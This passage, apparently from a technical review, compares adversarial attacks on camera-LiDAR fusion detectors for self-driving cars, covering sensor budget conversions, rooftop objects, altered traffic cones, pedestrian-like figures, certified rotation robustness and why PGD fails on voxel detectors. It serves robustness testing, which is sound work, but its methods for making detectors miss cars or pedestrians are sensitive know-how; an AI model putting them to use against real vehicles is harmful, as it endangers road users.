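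The attacker's gain matters as well. Kireev and colleagues define an attack's utility as its gain minus its cost, and they suggest reducing the gain to allow for the risk of detection. This would account for checks such as CARLO without having to judge what a person can see. They also found that defences that treat every successful attack as equally important can do worse against attackers who value some successes more. Object-detection scores such as mAP have the same limitation, because they don't distinguish between hiding a pedestrian 10 m ahead and hiding one 60 m away on the pavement, even though the first is more useful to an attacker who wants to cause a crash.

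### What each reference makes equal

The reference quantities measure different things, so two budgets can be equal relative to one and far apart relative to another. The table gives the conversion rate wherever the examples above determine one.

| Reference | What equal fractions mean | What can still differ | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range (255 levels, 120 m) | The same share of what the sensor can record | Importance of the change to objects in the scene | 0.47 m per level |
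| Object (contrast of 10 levels, length of 4 m) | The same share of one object's contrast or size | Effects on objects of other colours and sizes | 0.4 m per level |
| Noise (0.5 levels, 3 cm) | The same multiple of ordinary measurement error | Number of inputs the attacker can coordinate | 0.06 m per level |
| Perceptibility | The same chance that a person notices | Visibility to automatic checks | None without a test on people |
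| Share of elements | The same fraction of pixels and points changed | Size and effect of each change | None |
| Capability or cost | The same demand on the attacker | Damage done and value to the attacker | None in general |

The hypothetical fusion model described earlier had a break-even rate of 0.075 m per level. Dividing each budget by numerical range or by the object's size and contrast makes LiDAR the model's weaker sensor, while dividing by noise makes the camera weaker. The result for noise depends on the light, and with LiDAR noise of 3 cm, LiDAR becomes the weaker sensor if camera noise falls below 0.4 levels.

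A tester could instead choose the budgets by how much damage they do, but the scale would then depend on the model being tested. Among the references that don't depend on the model, noise is the most suitable for testing whether a detector tolerates ordinary sensor errors, and capability or cost for deciding which attack to defend against first. Numerical range offers little beyond convenience. Reporting ε in levels and γ in metres alongside the fractions lets a reader with a different purpose divide by another reference.

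## Attacking both sensors with one physical change

A tester can also limit how much the scene changes instead of how much the data changes. The budget might then be the size of an object on a car's roof or the angle a car may turn. A simulation computes what the camera and the LiDAR would each record, so the tester doesn't have to set ε or γ.

Attacking both sensors with one physical change excludes pairs of inputs that no real scene could produce. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) criticise Wang and colleagues for changing the image and the point cloud independently. The image could then show a car in one place while the point cloud puts it 0.3 m to the left, and both could be within budget. An attacker who can only alter objects on the street could not create that pair, though one who has broken into the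 self-driving car's software could.

### From one object to two kinds of data

The simulation starts with an object's shape and surface colour. It replaces the camera pixels the object would cover, adds LiDAR points where the beams would hit the object, and removes any points hidden behind it. If every step is differentiable, an attacker can follow the gradient of the loss back from the pixels and points to the shape and colour.

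One physical change can affect one sensor's data much more than the other's. Pushing a panel 10 cm toward the scanner moves its LiDAR points about 10 cm closer but may change only the pixels near its edges. Repainting the panel from black to white can change its pixels by up to 255 levels without moving its LiDAR points.

The sensors also record very different amounts of data about the same object. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) placed a simulated traffic cone 6.5 m ahead of the car and capped it at 34 LiDAR points per sweep. If the cone were 0.7 m tall and the camera had a focal length of 1,250 pixels, the cone would be about 135 pixels high and cover about 4,500 pixels. The sensors' resolution determines how many pixels and points the object gets, so the tester doesn't have to decide how many pixels equal one point.

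### An object on a car's roof

Tu and colleagues' object sits on the roof of another car and is meant to make a detector miss that car or report cars that don't exist. They optimised one object for all the cars in a dataset, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance. They limited the object to a box with bounds of 0.8 m lengthways, 0.8 m sideways and 0.5 m vertically. Their formula applies these bounds to the absolute value of each coordinate, which would allow an object 1.6 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1 m high.

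Tu and colleagues tested the object on a fusion detector called MMF, using 12,284 cars from KITTI and 77,818 from XENITH, a larger dataset of daytime city driving in North America. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed a car it had found before, or made a new false detection of a car.

They also optimised objects against one sensor at a time, ignoring the gradient from the other. Each object still appears in the data of both sensors, so these are not single-sensor attacks in the sense used so far.

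| Object optimised against | Success on KITTI | Success on XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensor (random shape and colour) | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LiDAR | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Image | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Both | 34.7% | 49.8% |

Optimising against the image was far more effective than optimising against the LiDAR. A strange object on the roof sometimes causes detection errors without any optimisation, so the random objects serve as a baseline. Above that baseline, the LiDAR attack gained only 2.5 percentage points on KITTI, compared with 20.8 for the image attack. On XENITH, adding the LiDAR gradient to the image gradient gained almost nothing.

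The box does leave room for a damaging shape. An earlier shape attack succeeded 33% of the time on each dataset against a detector that used LiDAR alone. The fusion detector was harder to fool this way, presumably because the camera gave it evidence that the shape didn't disturb much. (Whether a second sensor makes a car more vulnerable overall is a separate question.)

Some of the false cars appeared far from the object. MMF projects LiDAR points into the image and attaches image features to them there, so a distant point can land right beside the rooftop object and pick up the object's features. Adversarial training, combined with layers that filter noise from the image features, reduced the share of hidden cars on XENITH from 43.2% to 3.6%, but the share of attacks that produced false cars fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Making image features more robust doesn't fix the way the detector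 matches them with points.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021), Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test on KITTI. They attacked EPNet, a fusion model, and F-PN, which finds cars in the image first and then processes only the LiDAR points in the matching wedge of space. For EPNet, their LiDAR attack optimised the shape of a grey object, while their image attack optimised the colour of a fixed sphere.

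| Object on the roof | Cars hidden from F-PN | Cars hidden from EPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 24.4% | 5.5% |
| LiDAR attack | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| Image attack | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Both | 55.6% | 63.2% |

The EPNet results agree with those for MMF. For F-PN the gap is much smaller, and which attack lowers average precision more depends on how hard the cars are to detect. On KITTI's easy cars, F-PN scored 37.4 under the LiDAR attack and 50.7 under the image attack. On the hard cars, the image attack did more damage, lowering the score to 31.1, compared with 39.1 for the LiDAR attack. The F-PN tests were also less physically realistic, because the object in each one-sensor attack appeared only in that sensor's data.

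Optimising the shape seems to barely change the attack's success rate against EPNet when the object is grey, but it adds 14.6 percentage points when the colour is optimised too. This gain may not come through the LiDAR. The optimised shape could be up to 120 cm wide, compared with 80 cm for the sphere, so the attacker may have had a larger surface to paint. Changing the shape also changes the object's outline in the camera image.

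The size limits in the two studies probably differ, although they look similar. Abdelfattah and colleagues kept the object for F-PN inside a box 80 cm on each side, whereas a bound of 0.8 m on the absolute value of a coordinate allows a width of 1.6 m.

### Swapping the data of one sensor

Optimising against one sensor shows what an attacker gains by designing for it, but not which sensor's data caused the failure, since both sensors recorded the object. To separate each sensor's effect, Cui and colleagues altered the colour and shape of the traffic cone, then gave the detector the altered cone in the camera data only, in the LiDAR data only, or in both.

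The cone appeared at 181 places in 86 nuScenes scenes. The score in the table is the detector's highest confidence in a traffic cone within 1 m of the correct position. A cone counts as hidden if its score drops from at least 0.3 to below 0.3.

| Data showing the altered cone | BEVFusion: score | BEVFusion: hidden | DeepInteraction: score | DeepInteraction: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | – | 0.543 | – |
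| Camera | 0.372 | 44 of 180 | 0.049 | 181 of 181 |
| LiDAR | 0.241 | 116 of 180 | 0.366 | 51 of 181 |
| Both | 0.180 | 148 of 180 | 0.017 | 181 of 181 |

Replacing the LiDAR data hurt BEVFusion more than replacing the camera data did, but the opposite was true for DeepInteraction. The attacks on these two fusion models were of the same kind, at the same places and with the same limits. The finding that image attacks are stronger therefore doesn't hold for fusion models in general, even when the attack is physical.

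Cui and colleagues optimised the cone's colour separately for each detector, so the two detectors weren't tested on exactly the same cone. The swapped inputs are also physically impossible, because no real cone can appear altered in the camera image and unaltered in the LiDAR point cloud. The tester needs this mismatch to find out which sensor's data caused the error.

### Measuring joint success

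A tester can also measure how often one object defeats the whole system, instead of which sensor is weaker. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) generated pedestrian-like figures from text descriptions and placed them 5 to 15 m ahead of the car in nuScenes scenes. A language model edited the descriptions using only the boxes and confidence scores the detectors returned. An attack succeeded if both the camera detector YOLOv10x and the camera-LiDAR fusion detector MambaFusion missed the figure.

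| Figure optimised against | Camera detector misses | Fusion detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.0% | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| Camera detector | 78.0% | 23.0% | 20.3% |
| Fusion detector | 15.0% | 87.0% | 13.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 96.0% | 64.0% |

The joint success rate of 64.0% does not depend on any conversion between pixels and points. It is also the lowest rate possible given the other two numbers in that row (68 + 96 − 100 = 64), so at least one detector missed the figure in every trial.

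These numbers can't be used to rank the camera against the LiDAR, because the fusion detector uses both and no detector used LiDAR alone. The search also missed the best figure for the fusion detector, since the figure optimised against both detectors fooled that detector more often than the figure optimised against it alone.

Li and colleagues list success rates for earlier attacks and leave blank any entry that doesn't apply. NI-FGSM, which changes only images, has a success rate of 71.4% against the camera detector, and AdvPC, which moves LiDAR points, has 67.3% against the fusion detector. Neither has an entry for the other detector, which makes it harder to use the two rates to compare the sensors. Li and colleagues also warn that these attacks are not directly comparable with their own.

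The filled entries need some caution because two earlier attacks have joint success rates of 16.3% and 20.9%, but only 12.5% and 18.6% against the camera detector. An attack can't make both detectors miss more often than it makes one of them miss, so these rates can't all describe the same trials. The new attack's advantage over those two is therefore uncertain.

In the joint attack on DAL described earlier, Yang and colleagues used a patch for the camera and a separate shaped object for the LiDAR. They did not limit the patch's colours, and they set its size in proportion to the target. They used a penalty to keep the object's shape close to the original.

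The paper gives no score for DAL without an attack, so DAL's mAP of 0.20 for cars and 0.13 for pedestrians under the patches alone is hard to interpret. BEVDet, a camera-only detector, scored 0.22 and 0.14 on clean data from the same simulator. If DAL's clean scores were similar, the patches lowered them very little.

Yang and colleagues also connected a detector to a simple driving program, which sped the vehicle up to 16 m/s unless the detector found an obstacle within 20 m. When the attack hid a car travelling ahead at 8 m/s, the vehicle kept accelerating and hit it. Crashes can be used to compare the damage from attacks on any sensor, although the tester still has to decide how large a patch and what kind of object to allow.

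### Guarantees for a turning or moving car

The physical change can be ordinary movement on the road rather than a strange object. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certified how well detectors find a car ahead when it turns by up to 30 degrees either way, or when its distance varies between 10 and 15 m. These changes are far larger than the budgets above. For example, turning a car 4 m long and 1.8 m wide by 30 degrees moves its corners by 1.1 m.

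When the car itself turns, the correct box turns with it, so the test doesn't count a correct answer as an error. That error can occur when an attack moves LiDAR points directly.

The method is a form of randomized smoothing that adds noise to both the image and the point cloud and uses the median confidence score. To certify rotation, Huang and colleagues:

1. divided the range from −30 to 30 degrees into 600 steps of 0.1 degrees
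2. ran the detector on 1,000 noisy copies at each step
3. took a low percentile of the confidence scores at each step, to allow for the angles in between
4. used the lowest of these values as the guaranteed confidence over the whole range

The percentile in the third step is

Φ(−√(M_cam²/σ_cam² + M_lid²/σ_lid²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. M_cam is the largest ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle and the image at the nearest tested angle, and M_lid is the same for the point cloud. σ_cam and σ_lid are the noise levels for the image and the point cloud. If M_cam/σ_cam is 0.6 and M_lid/σ_lid is 0.8, the square root is 1 and the percentile is about 16. A larger M_cam or M_lid gives a lower percentile and a weaker guarantee.

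The formula divides each change by the noise in the same sensor's data, so it never adds intensity levels to metres. Storing the point cloud in centimetres multiplies both M_lid and σ_lid by 100 and leaves their ratio unchanged. This is an advantage over the certificate in *SAGG*, which depended on the unit of length. The guarantee assumes that within each tiny step, the data differ most between the step's two ends. Huang and colleagues checked this by experiment but couldn't prove it.

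The formula allows a different noise level for each sensor, but the main experiments used the same value for both sensors, which was 0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for changes in distance. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and coordinates are in metres, noise of 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 intensity levels in the image and 25 cm in the point cloud. The ratio is 3.9 mm per intensity level, the same as under a shared ℓ∞ bound.

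The noise levels are settings of the defence and don't limit the attacker, who may turn the car by any angle in the range. They can still change which model looks more robust. The table gives the share of scenes in which the detector is guaranteed to find the car with a confidence of at least 0.8 for any turn of up to 30 degrees.

| Model | Sensors | Noise of 0.25 | Noise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
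| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 30.7% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 79.0% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 100% |

MonoCon is ahead of CLOCs at the lower noise level and far behind at the higher one. Since the defender chooses the noise, a fairer comparison would tune σ_cam and σ_lid for each model and use its best result. Using the better of these two settings for each model, CLOCs would be slightly ahead, 79.0% to 75.8%. Setting different noise levels for the two sensors might help the fusion models further.

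The comparison between camera and LiDAR also depends on the confidence threshold. SECOND does very poorly at a threshold of 0.8, but at a threshold of 0.2 and noise of 0.25, its guarantee covers 100% of the scenes, against 91.9% for MonoCon. Under rotation, SECOND always detects the car, though with lower confidence. With a common physical budget, the tester no longer has to compare pixel levels with metres, but still has to choose what counts as a detection.

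### Shape against colour

Even when one object attacks both sensors, its shape and colour need limits in different units. Tu and colleagues limited the object's shape in metres but stated no limit on its colour. The camera records both properties, while their simulated LiDAR records only shape, so the attacker has more freedom against the camera.

The object's surface consists of 320 triangles joined at 162 corners, which have 486 coordinates in total. Each triangle carries a 5 by 5 grid of colours, which makes 24,000 colour values. An attack on the image can change both the coordinates and the colours, whereas an attack on the LiDAR can change only the coordinates. This difference may explain part of the gap on XENITH between the image attack's success rate of 49.6% and the LiDAR attack's 15.3%. If the colour had to stay within 10 levels of grey and the object could be 3 m long, the LiDAR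 attack might have been stronger.

An attacker can paint an object one colour about as easily as another, but a larger object is harder to mount on a car. Limiting size but not colour is therefore reasonable for this attacker. The conclusion is then that paint does more harm than shape on an object of that size. This is useful, but narrower than a claim that the camera is the weaker sensor.

Cui and colleagues limited both properties, so we can check how much the limits matter. In their main tests on the two fusion models, the colour of the cone's surface could change by up to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 102 levels, and its shape by up to 10 cm. They repeated the colour attack with a limit of 0.08, or about 20 levels. The table shows how much each change lowered the detection score.

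| Change to the cone | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, up to 20 levels | 15.1% | 75.6% |
| Colour, up to 102 levels | 17.1% | 94.8% |
| Shape, up to 10 cm | 45.1% | 37.7% |

The shape change did more damage to BEVFusion than either colour change did, but it did less damage to DeepInteraction than either. The objection is right that someone has to choose the limits, but a fivefold difference in the colour budget doesn't reverse the order for either model. A much smaller shape budget could still reverse the result for BEVFusion.

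Cui and colleagues searched for colours more thoroughly than for shapes. They used gradients to optimise the colour but chose the shape from 12 candidates prepared in advance, so a better search might find a more damaging shape within the same 10 cm. They also ran an adapted version of an older attack, MSF-ADV, which optimises the shape directly and could move each coordinate by up to 20 cm, or 35 cm in a straight line. It lowered DeepInteraction's score by 59.9%, more than the chosen shape did but less than the smaller colour change. It lowered BEVFusion's score by only 0.3%, despite the looser limit. Readers can therefore infer little about the damage from the limit in centimetres unless they also know the search method.

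The simulations also leave out how a surface's material or colour affects LiDAR returns. A real laser pulse returns weakly, or not at all, from surfaces that absorb or deflect it. Tu and colleagues don't model reflective or transparent materials, and Cui and colleagues draw the strength of each return from the same distribution whatever the cone's colour. A real attacker could choose a coating that removes LiDAR points without changing the object's shape, so these tests may underestimate what an attacker can do to the LiDAR.

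Li and colleagues replace the numerical limits with a penalty for figures that look unnatural. The penalty compares a figure's size with that of an average pedestrian, and its geometry with that of 71,073 pedestrians from nuScenes. Removing the penalty raised joint success from 64.0% to 80.4%, but made the figures' geometry much less like that of the nuScenes pedestrians.

The penalty also involves a choice of units. It adds a difference in size, which is a length, to a unitless measure of dissimilarity and weights them equally. Unless the sizes are rescaled first, switching from metres to centimetres would make the size difference count 100 times as much. The penalty ignores colour, which is limited only by a list of about 30 phrases that the language model can use to describe the figure's appearance.

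### Other physical changes and other attackers

Results for one kind of physical change may not hold for another. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, FocalsConv had a guarantee in every scene for turns of up to 30 degrees, but in none when the distance could vary from 10 to 15 m. CLOCs had a guarantee in 61.3% of scenes for the same distance range. To give both changes a single score, a tester would have to decide how many degrees are equivalent to a metre.

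An adversarial object can lose much of its effect in new conditions. The object that Tu and colleagues optimised on XENITH succeeded 49.8% of the time there but only 18.2% of the time on KITTI. They suggest that differences in image resolution and hardware are partly responsible.

Testing a detector against a rooftop object also shows little about how it would handle an attacker who changes every pixel by 2 levels or fires a laser at the scanner. The object completely changes a small part of the image and leaves most of the rest unchanged, while an ℓ∞ attack changes the whole image slightly. Tu and colleagues warn that adversarial training against their object may not protect a detector from other perturbations. A carmaker worried about software intrusion would still need tests with budgets measured in pixel levels and metres.

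"Physical" describes the limits these studies place on the attack, but none of the objects were built. Researchers added the rooftop objects, the cone and the pedestrian figures digitally to recorded scenes, and ran the other tests in a simulator. A printed object would have slightly different colours, and real light and LiDAR returns would differ from the simulated ones. Cui and colleagues leave tests with a manufactured cone and real sensors to future work.

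## Whether equal budgets mean equally strong attacks

Comparing two models under the same attack on the same sensor avoids having to convert between image and point-cloud budgets, but it assumes that equal budgets make equally hard tests. That would be true if the attack were perfect, because it would find the most damaging perturbation the budget allows for each model. Real attacks are imperfect searches, and the same search can work well on one model and badly on another. When it works badly, the model keeps a high score and looks more robust than it is.

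### How a moved point reaches the network

Many LiDAR networks convert the point cloud into a regular form before processing it, and this conversion affects how much of a point's displacement remains.

A voxel-based detector divides space into a 3D grid of small boxes called voxels. It ignores the empty voxels and describes each of the others with a few numbers, often just the mean position of its points. The SECOND detector's voxels are 5 cm long, 5 cm wide and 10 cm high. If one of four points in a voxel moves 2 cm and stays inside, the mean moves only 0.5 cm. If a point crosses into another voxel, it may land in one that was empty or leave its old one empty.

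In the depth maps that Wang and colleagues used, moving a point 0.3 m sideways can change the depth sharply at the edge of an object. On a flat surface, such as the back of a van, the same move barely changes the map because neighbouring points are at nearly the same depth.

A bird's-eye-view map divides the ground into cells and records what is above each one. If the cells are 10 cm wide, the same sideways move shifts the point by three cells. According to Wang and colleagues, this kind of map fully preserves each point's displacement, while projection and interpolation partly smooth it out of a depth map. They suggest that this is why AVOD, which uses a bird's-eye-view map, was much more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks than their own models, which use depth maps. They didn't test this explanation separately, and AVOD also differs from their models in other ways.

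### A detector that improved under attack

Zhang and colleagues found that voxels can make a standard attack fail. They tested eight LiDAR detectors with the per-point bounds described earlier. At 7 cm, SECOND scored 103.19% of its clean mAP under PGD, so it did slightly better on the attacked data. They then reversed the attack, moving every point opposite to the direction given by the gradient. The table shows SECOND's mAP under each attack on KITTI, as a percentage of its clean value.

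| γ (cm) | Standard PGD | Reversed PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.63 | 99.58 |
| 1 | 101.26 | 97.67 |
| 3 | 99.71 | 95.12 |
| 5 | 101.78 | 91.95 |
| 7 | 103.19 | 85.74 |
| 10 | 93.77 | 70.80 |

A tester who ran only the standard attack would conclude that SECOND is almost immune to displacements of up to 7 cm.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the standard attack's failure. The first is that SECOND sees only the mean position f of the N points in a voxel, so every point pᵢ in it has the same gradient:

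∂L/∂pᵢ = (1/N) × ∂L/∂f

The attack therefore has to move all the points in a voxel together. The second reason is that the gradient only predicts how the loss changes if a voxel's mean shifts while the voxel stays in place. A displacement of several centimetres often takes a point into another voxel, so the network receives a different set of voxels from the one used to compute the attack.

They also tried keeping every point in its original voxel, wherever the attack had moved it. SECOND then kept 98.63% of its mAP at 10 cm. Changing the means alone does very little, so most of the possible damage seems to come from filling and emptying voxels, which the gradient doesn't reflect.

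Zhang and colleagues reversed the direction as an experiment and don't fully explain why it helped. One possibility is that crossing a voxel boundary reverses a point's movement relative to its voxel. Suppose that, according to the gradient, a point 3 cm from the rear edge of a 5 cm voxel should move forward within it. Moving the point forward by 4 cm puts it 2 cm from the rear edge of the next voxel, which is 1 cm further back than before. Moving it back by 4 cm puts it 4 cm from the rear edge of the previous voxel, which is 1 cm further forward.

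This would also explain why reversal stops working when the voxels are large, since fewer points then cross a boundary. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 10 cm attack on versions of SECOND with four voxel sizes:

| Voxel size (cm) | Standard PGD | Reversed PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 × 10 | 93.77 | 70.80 |
| 10 × 10 × 20 | 101.10 | 74.23 |
| 16 × 16 × 40 | 93.61 | 97.37 |
| 20 × 20 × 40 | 89.55 | 101.78 |

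The standard attack is stronger for the two larger sizes. Under the stronger attack in each row, SECOND looks much more robust with 20 cm voxels than with 5 cm voxels. However, neither attack accounts for what happens when a point changes voxel, so the difference may come from the attacks rather than the detector.

### Robust detectors or weak attacks

The same doubt applies to comparisons between detectors. Zhang and colleagues also tested transferred attacks, computed on one network and applied to another. The source networks were other detectors, detectors trained on Waymo, and a segmentation network. The table compares direct PGD with the most damaging result they report for each detector under any 10 cm displacement attack. The direct attacks on voxel-based detectors already use the reversal.

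| Detector | Input form | mAP kept under direct PGD | Lowest mAP kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel-RCNN | Voxels | 80.2% | 47.8% |
| Part-A² | Voxels | 75.1% | 44.1% |
| SECOND | Voxels | 70.8% | 41.9% |
| PDV | Voxels | 61.6% | 48.9% |
| PV-RCNN | Voxels and points | 49.8% | 37.7% |
| 3DSSD | Points | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| PointRCNN | Points | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| PointPillar | Pillars | 7.3% | 7.3% |

An attacker with full access to a detector should be able to do at least as much damage as one without it, since they could also use attacks transferred from other networks. When a transferred attack does more damage than one optimized directly on the detector, the direct search has missed a stronger attack. For SECOND, the most damaging attack was transferred from a network that wasn't a detector.

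The ranking also changes. PDV is the weakest of the four voxel-based detectors under direct PGD but the strongest in the last column. Zhang and colleagues describe PDV as less robust than SECOND, which is true under direct PGD but not for the worst results in their study.

The gap between voxel-based and point-based detectors shrinks but doesn't disappear. Zhang and colleagues warn that the direct attacks can't establish that voxel-based detectors are more robust, but after considering the transferred attacks, they still judge that these detectors generally are. That seems reasonable for the attacks they ran, though an attack designed around the voxel grid might narrow the gap further.

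PointPillar's weakness comes mostly from how it describes points. It sorts them into pillars, which are voxels that span the full height of the scene, and describes each point by its absolute position, its distance from the pillar's centre and its distance from the mean of the pillar's points. When Zhang and colleagues removed the two distances, PointPillar kept 64.25% of its mAP at 10 cm instead of 7.28%. Changing the width of the pillars made little difference. The two distances may be so easy to exploit because a 10 cm shift is large compared with a point's distance from the centre of a narrow pillar, but tiny compared with a position tens of metres from the scanner.

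Gkillas and colleagues got similar results with PGD in 2026. With a 10 cm budget on KITTI, SECOND kept 65.48% of its mAP and PointPillars kept 10.59%. Gkillas and colleagues suggest that voxel-based detectors are less sensitive to displacement. Their results show that the finding is repeatable, but not whether the attack is weak.

### Attacks that account for voxels

Tao, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network*, built an attack that anticipates changes in the voxels. A voxel is normally either occupied (1) or empty (0), and a value that jumps between the two has no useful slope for an attacker to follow. They replaced the jump with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Each nearby point gets a value r that is close to 1 near the voxel's centre and falls towards 0 outside it. The voxel's occupancy is then

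1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

which is close to 1 if any of the n points is well inside. They also included empty voxels next to occupied ones, so that the gradient could show what would happen if a point moved in. This increased the number of voxels by about half. On two datasets of indoor scenes, the attack left segmentation scores about 20% lower on average than attacks that ignored the changes. A later paper, *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (2022), also describes how to carry gradients from the network's output all the way back to the individual points.

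These tests show that a better search can do more damage to a voxel-based network. They involved segmentation rather than car detection, so we can't tell from them how much SECOND's performance would drop.

In 2026, Chandorkar and colleagues replaced FGSM and PGD with attacks designed for LiDAR detectors, because the older methods don't account for steps such as sorting points into voxels. They found that shifting points harmed voxel-based detectors more than pillar-based ones, whereas results with PGD suggest the opposite. For CenterPoint, a voxel-based detector, shifting points reduced average precision for cars on nuScenes by 65.5%.

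The earlier ranking may still be right, since the two studies tested different detectors with different attacks. Chandorkar and colleagues also chose their attacks so that at least one would suit each detector, and they expected the shifting attack to suit voxel-based designs. A fair comparison would therefore use each detector's worst result across all the attacks.

Even an attack that needs no gradients can vary greatly in effect. *LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, to place a few extra points near an object, and reports success rates of up to 90% on three detectors. Gkillas and colleagues reduced SECOND's mAP by about 25% with a version of LiDAttack, but when Chandorkar and colleagues applied LiDAttack to CenterPoint, its precision on nuScenes cars rose by 0.1%. The measures and settings differ,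 but testing CenterPoint with LiDAttack alone would have made it look almost invulnerable.

### One step and ten steps on images

Image attacks don't have the voxel problem, because pixels stay in place during an attack, but they can still be weak. Zhu and colleagues attacked the camera images of BEVFusion with FGSM and with ten-step PGD. As ε increased from 2 to 8 levels, the model's NDS rose from 58.8 to 61.4 under FGSM but fell from 43.3 to 36.1 under PGD.

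FGSM uses only the slope at the original image, which predicts the loss well over a tiny step. At ε = 0.1, the two attacks were almost equally effective, with an NDS of 68.1 under FGSM and 68.2 under PGD. Over a larger step, the loss can curve away from that prediction, and FGSM overshoots. Zhu and colleagues give much the same explanation. PGD can adjust its direction along the way.

By interpolation between the published values, PGD at an ε of about 0.35 does as much damage as FGSM at ε = 8. With the same LiDAR attack, a tester who used FGSM on the camera would therefore find a break-even rate about 23 times lower than one who used PGD.

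The choice of attack also changes the comparison between models. Zhu and colleagues point out that at ε = 8, FGSM lowers the NDS of the fusion model BEVFusion by 10.0 points and that of the camera-only BEVFormer by 30.6. PGD lowers them by 35.3 and 44.3 points. BEVFusion still loses less, but the gap shrinks from 20.6 points to 9.0.

Using the same attack algorithm on both sensors doesn't make the comparison fair. PGD works better on a fixed grid of pixels than on points that can move between voxels. If a fusion model sorts its LiDAR points into voxels, PGD will probably come closer to the worst case for the camera than for the LiDAR, so the LiDAR will look more robust than it is.

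### Scores that are too good

One sign of a weak search in published results is that an attack without gradients beats an attack with them at the same budget. Gkillas and colleagues attacked the segmentation model LENet with Square Attack, which tries random changes to square regions of the range image. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Square Attack reduced the mIoU from 64.7 to 19.5, while the gradient-based PGD reduced it only to 38.3. Their PGD attack took 40 steps of one-fortieth of the budget each, so a value could reach its limit only if every step went in the same direction. Larger steps might have made the attack stronger.

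Preprocessing can also hide a detector's weakness from an attacker who doesn't know the input is being changed. Zhang and colleagues rotated attacked point clouds by 22.5 degrees before giving them to PointPillar, which raised the share of mAP it kept at 10 cm from 7.28% to 59.52%. When they computed the attack on the rotated cloud instead, PointPillar kept 7.66%, so the rotation had disrupted the original attack without making the detector more robust.

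After their adversarial training, SECOND had an mAP of 65.62 on clean data and 84.99 under a 10 cm attack. PDV and Part-A² also scored higher under attack than on clean data. The attack uses the correct boxes to compute its changes, so the models may have learned to use those changes to locate the objects. Whatever the cause, an attack that raises the score by 19 points is weak evidence of worst-case performance.

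Limits on a physical object's size don't measure attack strength reliably either. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) reports that when objects optimised against one detector were tried on others, neither their volume nor their ℓ2 norm consistently affected success. A larger area seen from above did consistently help to fool the detectors' bird's-eye-view boxes.

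### Choosing budgets by their effect

If equal budgets don't produce equally strong attacks, a tester could choose budgets at which the attacks do equal damage. Wang and colleagues did something like this when they trained AVOD with γ = 0.15 m instead of 0.3 m.

Matching budgets by the damage they cause fixes the result of a robustness test in advance. The invented fusion model from earlier loses 3 mAP points per intensity level and 40 per metre. A tester who wants each attack to lower mAP by 12 points would choose ε = 4 and γ = 0.3 m. For a second model that loses 3 points per level and 120 per metre, the tester would choose ε = 4 and γ = 0.1 m. Both models then lose 12 points to each attack, and both appear to have equally robust sensors, even though the second model's LiDAR input is three times as sensitive as the first's.

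When budgets are chosen to cause equal damage, the tester has to report the budgets as the result, because the damage no longer distinguishes the detectors. Interpolation of Zhang and colleagues' PGD results shows PointPillar falling to about 86% of its clean mAP at roughly 0.8 cm, while SECOND needs 7 cm to fall that far. The useful comparison is that SECOND needs about nine times as much displacement under these attacks. That factor still depends on how well the attack searches for perturbations, since a stronger attack on SECOND would do the same damage with less than 7 cm.

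AVOD shows how a matched budget can mislead when a reader overlooks it. Training on LiDAR attacks reduced its clean mAP from 0.744 to 0.653, a loss of 12%, while early fusion lost 17% on the same dataset. AVOD seems to have coped better, but it trained against half the displacement. (Its score also covers only cars.)

Matching budgets by damage makes more sense for joint adversarial training than for measuring robustness. If the LiDAR attack ruins the point cloud while the camera attack barely changes the output, the model may learn to ignore the LiDAR. Budgets with similar effects encourage it to keep using both sensors. After joint training, AVOD was about as robust to LiDAR attacks as after training on LiDAR attacks alone, and much more robust to image attacks. Wang and colleagues don't report a run at 0.3 m, so it is unclear whether the smaller γ contributed.

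Zhang and colleagues balance training in a similar way, but between clean and attacked data. They give more weight to whichever has the larger loss, so that the other doesn't dominate. SECOND's clean mAP was 70.35 with this method and 65.62 with ordinary adversarial training.

Budgets that are balanced at the start of training may not stay balanced, because the model can become resistant to one attack faster than to the other. An engineer can adjust ε and γ during training, but the final test should use budgets fixed in advance and the strongest attacks available for each sensor.

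## Which claims about the weaker sensor survive

Researchers also disagree about whether sensors can be ranked without a conversion rate. Wang and colleagues treat camera and LiDAR budgets as incomparable. Zhou and colleagues used no conversion rate in their camera-radar study, yet reported "a clear asymmetry" between the two sensors, with the camera weaker. Both positions can be right, because only some claims about robustness need a conversion rate.

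### Three kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One model resists attacks on a given sensor better than another model does | TransFusion resists camera attacks better than BEVFusion | The same budget and norm, and an attack that searches about equally well on both models |
| One of a model's sensors is weaker than the other | CRN's camera is weaker than its radar | A conversion rate, the limits of a particular attacker, or a gap so large that the rate doesn't matter |
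| A fusion model is more vulnerable than a single-sensor model when the attacker changes every input | A camera-LiDAR detector is easier to defeat than a camera-only one | The same camera attack on both models, and a stated LiDAR budget for the fusion model |

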